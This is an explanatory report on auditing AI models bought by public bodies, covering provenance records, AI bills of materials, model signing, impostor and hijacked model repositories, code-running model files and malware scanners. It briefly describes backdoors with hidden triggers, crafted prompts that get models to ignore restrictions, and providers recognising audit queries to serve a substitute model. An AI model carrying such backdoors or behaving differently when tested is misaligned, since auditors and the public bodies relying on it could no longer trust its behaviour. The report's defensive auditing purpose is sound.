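# Auditing third-party AI models and APIs for provenance and security in public procurement

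## What governments buy and what an audit of it can see

Public bodies get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) from outside suppliers, often through a chain of firms. An audit of such a system is a structured check of what it is and whether a public body can use it safely. Auditors examine the model's provenance, which is the record of who made it, what they made it from, and who changed it, and check whether the delivered copy matches that record. They also examine the security of the model and of the government data that passes through it.

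US federal agencies have to file inventories of their AI uses. The inventories list more than 3,600 uses in 2025 at 41 agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives nearly the same total but counts 56 agencies. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the uses in full deployment, though most inventory entries don't say who developed the system. City governments also buy most of their AI tools from vendors, according to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). Governments seldom get a system they can take away and examine. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 purchases at four federal agencies, and most of the contracts were for services.

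### Models, weights and copies

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine its behavior. A large language model, which produces text, has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and alter the model. Many developers keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a buyer send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download but whose training data and code may be secret. Developers of fully open models also publish the architecture, code and training data.

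Firms further down the chain usually modify the model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a particular use. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another, so the new model can acquire much of the old one's behaviour without sharing any of its weights. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, which cuts costs but can change how the model behaves. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits.

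Engineers compare hashes to tell whether two files are the same. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Fine-tuning and quantization both change the file, so an auditor can't tell from a mismatch alone whether someone adapted the model honestly or tampered with it.

### Four ways of buying

When a public body buys API access from a model's developer, the developer runs the model, decides when to update it and receives every request. The purchase may still go through a reseller. The US General Services Administration (GSA) lists AI products for agencies on a page called *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's current term for AI), and the entries for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok all direct the buyer to a reseller. The buyer needs to know whether the reseller only handles the order or also runs the service.

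An API can also come through a cloud company or reseller that hosts the model or forwards requests. Amazon's US government cloud offers closed GPT models alongside the open-weight GPT OSS and Nemotron, all approved for sensitive government workloads, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Such approvals concern the security of the cloud service and don't establish what went into the model. GSA is also an intermediary through USAi, which offers several developers' models through a single API. Carahsoft (2026) announced that it would distribute the developer Cohere's models to government through its own reseller partners, which puts two firms between the developer and the agency.

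A buyer that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines avoids most of these intermediaries. When GSA (2025) announced an arrangement for federal use of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, it stressed that agencies keep full control over how they process and store data. The agency must then also secure and update the system. And since Meta gives Llama away, there may be no paid supplier that a contract could require to answer questions.

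Finally, governments also get AI inside ordinary software, sometimes without anyone having decided to buy it. GAO found that GSA acquired a program for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot the agency had not asked for. Open Contracting Partnership (2025) lists free pilots, grants and features inside existing tools among the ways AI bypasses procurement. Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) identifies renewals of broader technology contracts as another. In StateTech (2026), a JPMorgan Chase executive advises buyers to assume that every cloud service now contains AI, which is a prudent rule of thumb, though it comes from one executive.

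Microsoft's office software shows how hard it can be to tell which model an agency is using. Copilot, its AI assistant, accounted for 102 of the federal uses that GovExec reported, more than any other product. In the Copilot features of its office programs, Microsoft turns on models from another company, Anthropic, by default for EU and UK customers whose accounts were created after 25 March 2026. A separate, broader setting controls Anthropic models elsewhere in Copilot. While introducing that setting, Microsoft left it off by default in the EU and UK, excluded the models from its commitment to process European data within the EU, and did not offer them in its government clouds. In July 2026, eligible commercial customers also began to receive models that OpenAI runs on its own infrastructure. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, found it unclear how users would distinguish these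 from the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. A public body on a commercial account therefore has to follow default settings and product notices to know whose computers process its documents.

### Provenance questions and security questions

Provenance covers who made the model, what they made it from, and whether the delivered copy is that model. Establishing one of these does not establish the others. For example, a matching hash can show that a downloaded file is the one the developer released, but not what data the model was trained on. A supplier can also truthfully name the developer of its model but serve a cheaper one instead, a practice known as model substitution. Suppliers can document part of a model's provenance, for instance in an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets, software and services in a system.

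Security has to be checked separately from provenance. Someone may have tampered with the weights or the surrounding software before they reached the buyer. The model may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone trained into it and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A cleverly worded request or document may get the model to ignore its restrictions. The system may also send government data to machines outside the buyer's control, even if it otherwise works as described. Any of these problems can be present or absent whether or not the model's origin is well documented. Provenance still helps with testing, because a buyer who knows which open-weight model a product is built on can look up the flaws that others have found in it and check for them.

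### How much an auditor can reach

What an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier work about auditors' access and sets out which tests each form of it makes possible. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Partial or "grey-box" access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). Full or "white-box" access covers the weights and everything the model computes from them, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues added a category they call "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation, the developer's own test results and technical help from the developer's staff.

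Access to a model's weights does not guarantee access to the developer's documents, or vice versa. An agency that downloads an open-weight model has all the weights but may have no information about the training data, while a customer with a good contract may read the developer's internal test reports without having access to the weights.

Even partial access varies between providers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared 11 API providers in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, Google's Vertex AI for five, and Anthropic, Mistral, Nebius and Amazon's Bedrock for none. Providers change these policies, and the same open-weight model can come with probabilities from one host and without them from another, so a buyer should check the current policy of the specific host.

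"Grey-box" has a different meaning in some papers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses it to mean having the records of a deployment: logs, the standing instructions given to the model, the document stores it searches and the traces of any tools it used. An organisation that deploys someone else's model typically holds these records. They can show what a system did with an agency's data, but they contain token probabilities only if the provider returned them.

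### The argument over black-box testing

Casper and colleagues point out that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, such as backdoors. The choice of questions also affects the result, and a developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault. An outsider also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. Testing a finite set of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions.

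An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would move the model towards a failure, instead of trying inputs blindly. The auditor can also alter the model's internal state directly, or fine-tune it briefly to see whether abilities that the developer suppressed come back. Full access can also give stronger evidence that a problem is absent. If the worry is that a model flatters users according to their politics, black-box testing can only collect examples in which it does not, while an auditor with full access might find that the model's internal state contains no information about the user's politics. The authors concede that methods for reading internal states are immature and that some black-box attacks on language models compete well with the alternatives, but they argue that auditors with full access can use these methods in addition to all the black-box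 ones.

Developers worry that deeper access will leak their weights or trade secrets. In response, Casper and colleagues point to safeguards used in other industries, such as confidentiality agreements and inspection on the developer's premises, and to interfaces that let an auditor run tests on the weights without being able to copy them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit because it produces evidence about the system in use. This is right, and it matters to a public buyer, because an auditor cannot tell from weights the supplier hands over which weights will answer the agency's requests next month. Only querying the live service provides evidence of that. The paper also holds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong. Cai and colleagues describe how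 a provider could recognise likely test questions, send those to the genuine model and serve everything else from a cheaper one.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades access more finely than earlier work, separating access to the model from information about it and time to test it. It proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information, partly because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Time is often the tightest limit. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but outside testers of one 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had about a week.

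Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces both kinds of error a test can make. The false-negative rate is the share of faulty systems that a test passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound systems that it flags. Suppose an authority tests 200 services, ten of which secretly run a substitute model, using a test with a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It will catch eight of the ten and also flag nine or ten of the 190 honest services. A flagged supplier is then slightly more likely to be honest than not, so a flag is a good reason to investigate further but a poor basis for cancelling a contract.

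In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of confidence that an audit of a leading developer can give. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They also want governments to make such audits part of procurement. This would help most agencies more than running their own tests, because few could negotiate the same depth of access alone.

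### What each buying route normally gives

The table sets the usual position for each route. Contracts can improve on it.

| Buying route | What the buyer can normally examine | What normally stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| API from the developer | Inputs and outputs, sometimes token probabilities; published documents; the buyer's own logs | Weights, training data, the software that serves the model |
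| API through a cloud or reseller | The same, depending on the host; the host's security approvals | The copy the host runs, and any quantization or other change to it |
| Downloaded weights | All the weights, the serving software and complete logs | Training data and code, unless the model is fully open; the developer's staff |
| AI embedded in ordinary software | The product's behaviour on screen; administrator settings | Often the identity of the model; weights, token probabilities, the instructions the vendor adds |

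Few buyers seem to use the contract for this purpose. In the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency and 3.0% with cybersecurity. Haste is one cause. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract to meet a deadline, and officials told GAO that the contract's terms did not let them require the vendor to test the tool after award.

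### An example: the benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency buys a document assistant that reads claimants' letters and medical certificates, summarises them for caseworkers and drafts replies. It buys the assistant from an integrator, a firm that builds another company's model into the product a public body buys. The integrator downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on sample correspondence. A reseller of computing capacity hosts the fine-tuned model. The agency uses the assistant through an API and has a contract only with the integrator.

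Each party sees a different part of the system. The developer knows what it trained the original model on. The integrator holds the fine-tuned weights and the sample letters. The reseller controls the copy of the model that answers the agency's requests, and could quantize or replace it to save money. The agency has the inputs, the outputs, its own logs and whatever documents the integrator supplied. Its claimants' medical details pass through the machines of a company it has no contract with.

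An agency that buys a fine-tuned open-weight model as a live service can download the original model and study it in full, which a buyer of a closed model can't do. But the agency is paying for the fine-tuned version, and unless the integrator hands over a copy, the agency has nothing exact to compare the live service with.

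## Getting the supplier's record of what is inside

The benefits agency has a contract only with the integrator, so it can require only the integrator to answer questions. A sensible first request is an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), which takes little effort to ask for and contains information the agency needs for its later tests. The agency needs the name and version of the base model (the existing model that the integrator fine-tuned) before it can download the original for comparison.

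A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a program, much as a manufacturer's bill of materials lists the parts in a product. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, users can check the list to see whether it affects them. Ordinary SBOM standards don't capture the full complexity of AI systems, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). A model's behaviour depends on its training data and on any earlier models it derives from, so an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) lists these too. The buyer still needs the ordinary SBOM, because an AI system also contains a lot of conventional software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from other countries updated their SBOM guidance in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

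### The G7 list of fields

The main official guide to the contents of an AI-BOM is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published on 12 May 2026. The group consists of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, and it worked with the European Commission. It had outlined the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 2026 guide lists 50 fields in seven clusters.

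| Cluster | Fields | What the supplier records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the AI-BOM, when and with what tool; the author's digital signature |
| System | 9 | The product as a whole: its producer, version, components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, producer, version, hash, training and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | The data used to train and test each model, where it came from and how sensitive it is |
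| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

Most of the provenance information belongs in the models cluster. The model producer field can hold several names, so a supplier can list both the company that trained the original model and the firms that altered it. The version field identifies the release. Lineage, meaning the earlier models from which this one was fine-tuned or distilled, has no field of its own. The working group put it in the model's general description, alongside capabilities and known weaknesses. A supplier can easily omit it there, and software can't reliably extract it from free text, so a buyer should ask for it separately.

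The supplier also gives a hash of the weights or model file and names the hash algorithm. An author who doesn't have the file enters "unknown", as an integrator that uses a closed model through an API normally will. For training properties, such as whether the developer used human feedback, the supplier can link to existing documentation.

Under dataset provenance, the supplier describes where the data came from, how it was collected and labelled, and how any synthetic data was made. If the training data came from another company's model, an honest supplier would have to disclose that here. Few other items in the list would reveal this practice, known as distillation.

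The fields important to the safety of government data are in the system cluster. The supplier lists where data enters and leaves the system, and any external APIs the system uses, under data flow. If an assistant sends queries to a web search service, for example, the supplier should list that service. Under data usage, the supplier describes what it logs and whether it uses customers' data to improve the model.

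For a hosted model, it matters which company runs the servers and whether that company has quantized the weights, but neither fact has its own field. A supplier could record them under data flow and model properties, but the buyer will probably have to ask.

The list is voluntary and, according to the working group, creates no requirements, standards or legislation, so a vendor's claim that its AI-BOM is "G7-compliant" has no fixed meaning. A public body that wants particular fields has to name them in the contract. The agencies considered and left out a field for how much a system can decide on its own, though they thought it might become more relevant as AI agents spread. They add that an AI-BOM does little for security unless the buyer connects it to tools that scan for vulnerabilities.

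### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list doesn't prescribe a file format. Suppliers mostly use CycloneDX or SPDX, and software can read both. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) dates SPDX to 2010 and CycloneDX to 2017, and describes CycloneDX as more security-focused. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Ecma International has adopted it as the standard ECMA-424. The Linux Foundation develops SPDX, which became an international standard in 2021.

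CycloneDX treats a model as a component with its own type. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, shows how to describe Qwen-7B, an open-weight model. It lists Alibaba Cloud, which built the model, as the manufacturer, and Hugging Face, the website that distributes it, as the supplier. This distinction is useful to a government buyer because a domestic distributor can supply a model built by a foreign developer. The version is an identifier from Hugging Face's change-tracking system that points to one exact state of the files. If a developer publishes several quantized versions, each file can have its own entry.

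CycloneDX also has a "pedigree" section that lists the models a model was derived from. Each of these can have its own AI-BOM, so a buyer could in principle trace the chain back to the original model. Another structured section holds the model card, the document where a developer describes a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limitations. OWASP acknowledges that AI has changed since it designed the model card section, and plans to revise it.

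SPDX added AI models and datasets in version 3.0. ISO's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0*, which will replace the 2021 standard, is still a draft and is out for comment by ISO's members. The format has nine parts, called profiles. Only the core profile is mandatory, according to SPDX's *Introduction to Profiles*, and the profiles for AI and datasets are optional. SPDX's *AI* profile has two conformance requirements, both about licences, so a supplier can meet them without giving any information about training data or lineage.

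Either format will do for most buyers. An agency that already uses one for its ordinary software should probably ask for the same one, so that its existing tools can read the file. If the contract requires only "an AI-BOM in SPDX format", the supplier could deliver a nearly empty one.

### An AI-BOM for the benefits agency

The table shows part of an AI-BOM that the integrator in the running example might supply. The details are invented, but the field names follow the G7 list.

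| Field | Entry | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author and signature | The integrator, signed | Integrator |
| System producer and version | The integrator, release 2.1 | Integrator |
| System data flow | Letters go to the reseller's servers; summaries and drafts come back; no other external APIs | Integrator and reseller |
| System data usage | Requests kept for 30 days and not used for training | Reseller |
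| Model producer | The base model's developer (original training); the integrator (fine-tuning) | Integrator |
| Model description: lineage | Fine-tuned from the developer's March release | Integrator for this step; developer for anything earlier |
| Model hash value | Hash of the fine-tuned weights | Integrator |
| Training properties: fine-tuning | Trained on 20,000 letters with model replies | Integrator |
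| Training properties: base model | Link to the developer's model card | Developer |
| Dataset provenance: letters | Supplied by another agency, with names removed | Integrator |
| Dataset provenance: base model | Unknown | Developer |
| Dataset hash: base model | Unknown | Developer |
| Infrastructure software | Unknown | Reseller |

The integrator can fill in everything about its own work, and it can hash the base model because it downloaded the weights. It can't describe the base model's training data unless the developer has published a description, and it may not know whether the developer distilled the model from someone else's. It should enter "unknown" in these fields when it doesn't have the information.

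The integrator depends on the reseller for the entries about logging and infrastructure. It does business with the reseller and can ask, so the agency has less reason to accept "unknown" here than in the entries about the base model. It helps to make the supplier state whether it doesn't know the answer or has decided not to disclose it. An integrator that doesn't know how its host runs the model has a gap in its controls, and the agency should require it to close that gap before sending any medical certificates.

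The agency can also check part of the AI-BOM for itself. OWASP publishes a free tool that generates an AI-BOM for any public model on Hugging Face. The agency could run it on the base model and compare the results with the integrator's entries, which would catch a wrong version or licence. But both records would draw on the developer's statements, so a match wouldn't show that those statements are true.

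### Why a complete record can be false

Every field in an AI-BOM is a statement by whoever wrote it. The integrator could name a reputable base model after using another, and the file would still pass every format check. The signature shows who signed the AI-BOM and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its entries are correct. It therefore helps to establish who is responsible if an entry turns out to be wrong.

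Errors can also come from further up the supply chain, without anyone meaning to deceive. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models on Hugging Face that were labelled with one of three common permissive licences. These licences let others reuse a model freely on condition that the licence text and copyright notices stay with it. The full licence text was missing for 95.8% of the models. An AI-BOM built from the labels would still list a licence for each of them, even though the legal basis for reuse was uncertain.

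Similarly, if a developer doesn't record which model it started from, everyone who builds on its work inherits the gap. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that users can then unknowingly adopt a model that breaches a licence or carries biases from an undocumented parent. Merged models, which combine the weights of several others, are especially hard to trace.

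A hash is harder to get wrong, but it only helps someone who has the file. A buyer that downloads weights can compute the hash, compare it with the AI-BOM, and ideally also check the developer's signature on the model file. The benefits agency receives only text through an API, so it has no file to hash. Even with a copy of the fine-tuned weights and a matching hash, it couldn't tell whether the reseller had loaded that file. For an API buyer, the hash is useful mainly because it commits the supplier to a specific file, which the agency or an inspector can check for if they later get access to the servers.

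### How complete real records are

The largest study of AI-BOM completeness is Erfan, Ryan and Rahman's *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). They used the OWASP tool to generate AI-BOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each AI-BOM out of 100 based on which fields are filled in, and deducts points when important ones are missing. The mean score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

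| Field | Share of AI-BOMs with an entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version of the model | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The last row shows that almost every AI-BOM had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. A buyer that counts filled fields will therefore overestimate how much information it has received. The overall score also overstates how well a model is documented. Even the worst-documented model scored 46.6, partly because a fifth of the points are for structural fields, such as the file's serial number, that the tool fills in itself.

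The tool may have caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use, ethical considerations and training information were empty for all 97,940 models. Many model cards discuss intended use, so the tool probably fails to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction methods may affect which fields appear. The figures therefore show what a buyer gets from an automatically generated AI-BOM, and probably understate what developers have published.

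Models that came with a research paper and named their datasets were better documented. Of these, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that had neither a paper nor named datasets. A linked paper is therefore a quick but rough sign that the rest of the record is worth reading.

Model cards are a common source for these entries, but many models don't have one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, with a median length of about 238 words. But many of the site's models are hobby projects or minor variants, so these figures are a poor guide to the models a government is likely to buy.

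*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 major developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was about 41. It was 58 in 2024, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the 2025 index replaced or changed most of the questions. Companies did worst on the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they averaged 15% and eight scored zero. They averaged 31% on how they acquired the data. Seven companies disclosed which other models theirs depended on. Many of the companies publish a model card or technical report, but Wan and colleagues found that these often leave out basic facts such as the model's size and architecture.

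These results suggest that "unknown" will be a common entry for training data, even for large, well-resourced suppliers. A company can choose to disclose more, as IBM did. It scored 95 and earned every point on data and computing resources, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Both studies measured only public information, and a government customer may be able to get more in confidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to make such documentation more consistent. In July 2026 it published a draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), with templates for describing datasets and models. NIST plans to propose the final version as an international standard, which would also be voluntary. The draft leaves out whole AI systems because the practice of documenting them is less mature, so an agency buying a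 finished product would still need another way to document how the model, search tools and filters fit together.

### How to get suppliers to provide them

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes two ways AI-BOMs could become routine. On the supply side, industry and government would agree on a minimum set of fields, and vendors could then build tools to produce them. On the demand side, governments and other customers would start to require supply-chain records, giving suppliers a reason to keep them. Friedman led work on SBOMs in the US government for years, so he writes as an advocate.

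They think either route would be risky alone. Talks about a standard can drag on if no customer is waiting for the result. If every customer writes its own requirements first, suppliers have to present similar data in many different ways, and may fight the requirements altogether. They also criticise the G7 list because it is voluntary, so it sets no minimum requirement, and because fields such as "security controls" are so open-ended that two suppliers could fill them in quite differently. They object, too, that the agencies drew it up without broad participation from industry and others.

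They propose pursuing both routes on a linked timetable. A contractor would first have to keep an inventory of its software, models, datasets and services, good enough to tell quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects its product, but wouldn't yet have to hand over an AI-BOM. Meanwhile, a working group would settle the minimum fields, starting from a list of 21. Under their sample legislation, officials would have 540 days to finalise the fields and another 180 to update the procurement rules, about two years in all.

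This order seems right for most public buyers. Any supplier should be able to say what its product contains, whatever format the standard-setters choose. The drawback, as Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge, is that the supplier keeps the records at first, so the customer has to trust that they exist.

An obvious objection is that documentation takes staff time and can delay a release. Amironesei and Dunietz note both problems but add that good records can save work later. Friedman and Leiserson don't estimate the burden, but they try to limit it by favouring data that suppliers already have or can collect automatically. They are wary of some fields that governments might want, such as a dataset's country of origin, because developers often combine datasets from many countries. The burden would be heaviest for small integrators, which is a reason to ask for less when the system handles no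 sensitive data.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. The developers of many of the largest commercial models treat their training data and lineage as confidential, so the most widely used models will often have the least complete records. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps as "known unknowns". They hope that visible gaps and pressure from customers will change the norm. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than the developers of the leading models. Marking the gaps will achieve little unless buyers act on them, for instance by keeping a model of unknown lineage away from sensitive data.

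Suppliers may also comply only on paper, by producing a bill of materials with little useful information in it. Friedman and Leiserson count it as an advantage that a customer can easily check whether a bill of materials exists and is well formed. But the AI-BOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated were all well formed, and almost none had a useful description. The memo relies on contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification. These would deter a supplier from lying about a model's lineage, but they wouldn't do much about vague entries, which are rarely false. For those, a buyer could ask for evidence behind a few important entries. The benefits agency might ask the integrator for the download record of the base model and the logs from the fine-tuning run, which would be more useful than another 20 fields.

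## Checking that a model file is the one its developer released

A download record is more useful if someone checked the file when it arrived. In the running example, the integrator can check the base model before fine-tuning it, and the agency can check the copy it downloads for comparison. To check the file, the holder gets it from the developer's own account, compares its hash with one from another source, verifies any signature, records the results, and opens the file for the first time on an isolated machine.

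### Finding the developer's own copy

Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload an imitation of a well-known model. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text, as "openai/privacy-filter". An impostor soon uploaded a fake as "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the fake topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer, the security firm that identified the fake, thought these figures were almost certainly inflated. A buyer should follow a link to the model from the developer's own website and ignore the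 model's popularity.

A model's name does not guarantee that the file came from its original developer. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's name, and when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, looked for models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered although the authors' accounts no longer existed. For each service, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their own machines. Both services ran the code, which gave the researchers access to the environment hosting the model. They also found thousands of public code repositories that fetch models by names that could be taken over in the same way.

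The takeover is hardest to notice when an owner moves a model to a new account and then deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working until someone registers the old name and breaks the redirect. Google now scans daily for orphaned models, but Saraf and Balassiano considered the underlying risk unresolved when they published in September 2025.

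One recommended safeguard is "pinning", which means requesting one exact version by its identifier instead of whatever the model's name currently points to. Someone who takes over the name can't supply that version, so the download should fail. Another, for sensitive systems, is to keep a checked copy in the organisation's own storage.

### Comparing the hash

The holder has to get the developer's hash from a different source than the file, such as the developer's website or a signed AI-BOM, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can probably also replace the hash shown beside it.

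Computing a hash takes little extra time if the software does it during the download. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that a 140-gigabyte file took about 37 minutes to download on a test machine, and that hashing it during the download added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing the file afterwards brought the total to 57 minutes.

### Verifying the signature

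A developer creates a digital signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), so it is easier to sign them together. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a common format for this, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The signing tool lists every file with its hash and then signs the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature goes in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.

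To verify a model, the buyer obtains the signer's public key or certificate and checks the signature on the list of file hashes. The verification tool then recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the listed value. Verification fails if any hash differs.

A signer can use a long-lived key, but anyone who steals it can sign malicious files. Sigstore, a free signing system, reduces this risk. The signer logs in through an identity provider, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to that identity and records the signature in a public log. Checking these signatures requires a connection to Sigstore's public services, so Kliukovkin recommends conventional keys or certificates for networks cut off from the internet, which include some government networks.

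The buyer has to decide beforehand whose signature to accept. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its files, and they would have passed verification as the work of "Open-OSS". Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls the storage could also substitute an older release with a known flaw, or another model from the same developer, and its signature would still be valid. The check should therefore cover the model's name and version as well as the signer. It should also block the model if the signature is missing, since an attacker can delete it.

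*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends that developers sign a model both when training ends and when they publish it, because an insider could tamper with it in between. It also recommends that users verify the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the signer signed them. It doesn't show how the developer trained the model, and a backdoor already in the weights would pass the check. CoSAI similarly notes that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can attach signed statements about training data or test scores but, as with a signed AI-BOM, the signature doesn't show that they're true.

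The holder should then record the account it downloaded from, the exact version, the hash, the source of the comparison value, the signer's identity, the date, and the result. CoSAI suggests that a firm that alters a model should pass on the claims it has verified, along with its own signature. If the integrator does this, the agency gets evidence about the base model that only the integrator would otherwise have.

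### How common signing is

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These include versions of Meta's Llama, one of which is the example in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructions. The signature on such a model shows that NVIDIA published the files, but it isn't Meta's signature, so the buyer relies on NVIDIA to have started from the genuine model.

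Few systems seem to check signatures automatically. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that users still had to check them manually when downloading a model, although Red Hat ships a tool that can check models on systems set up to use it. He proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used program for running models, but its developers were still reviewing the proposal. An agency should therefore ask for a signature but be ready to rely on a hash from a separate source.

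### Formats that can run code

Some model files can run code as soon as a program opens them. PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, traditionally saves models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects that can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that steals passwords or takes control of the machine.

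The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so the file contains no code to run. Its loader also rejects a file if the weights don't fill it exactly, so nothing can be appended. A public body can reasonably require safetensors and make a supplier justify any exception.

File scanners look for dangerous code in the other formats. Most are static, meaning they read a file without running it and check it against a list of suspicious functions. An attacker can get past them by using an unlisted function that does the same thing as a listed one, or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't read.

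In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared four static scanners with ModelShield, their own tool, which runs each model and monitors what it does to the computer. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026, and ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One had gone undetected for three days and had 108 downloads. They also tested the tools on an existing collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files.

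| Tool | Share of the 41 malicious models found | Malicious test files found (of 84) | Harmless test files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 56% | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 80% | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 100% by definition | 47 | 0 |

The first column probably makes all the tools look better than they are, because it leaves out any malicious model that ModelShield missed. Fickling did badly on the test files because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive format. Only about one model in 3,500 was malicious, so most alarms from a scanner such as PickleScan will be false.

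Hugging Face scans uploads and labels them "Safe" if it finds nothing, while PyTorch Hub provides no such protection, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Hugging Face uses PickleScan along with other scanners. The label is useful, but it doesn't replace the agency's own checks.

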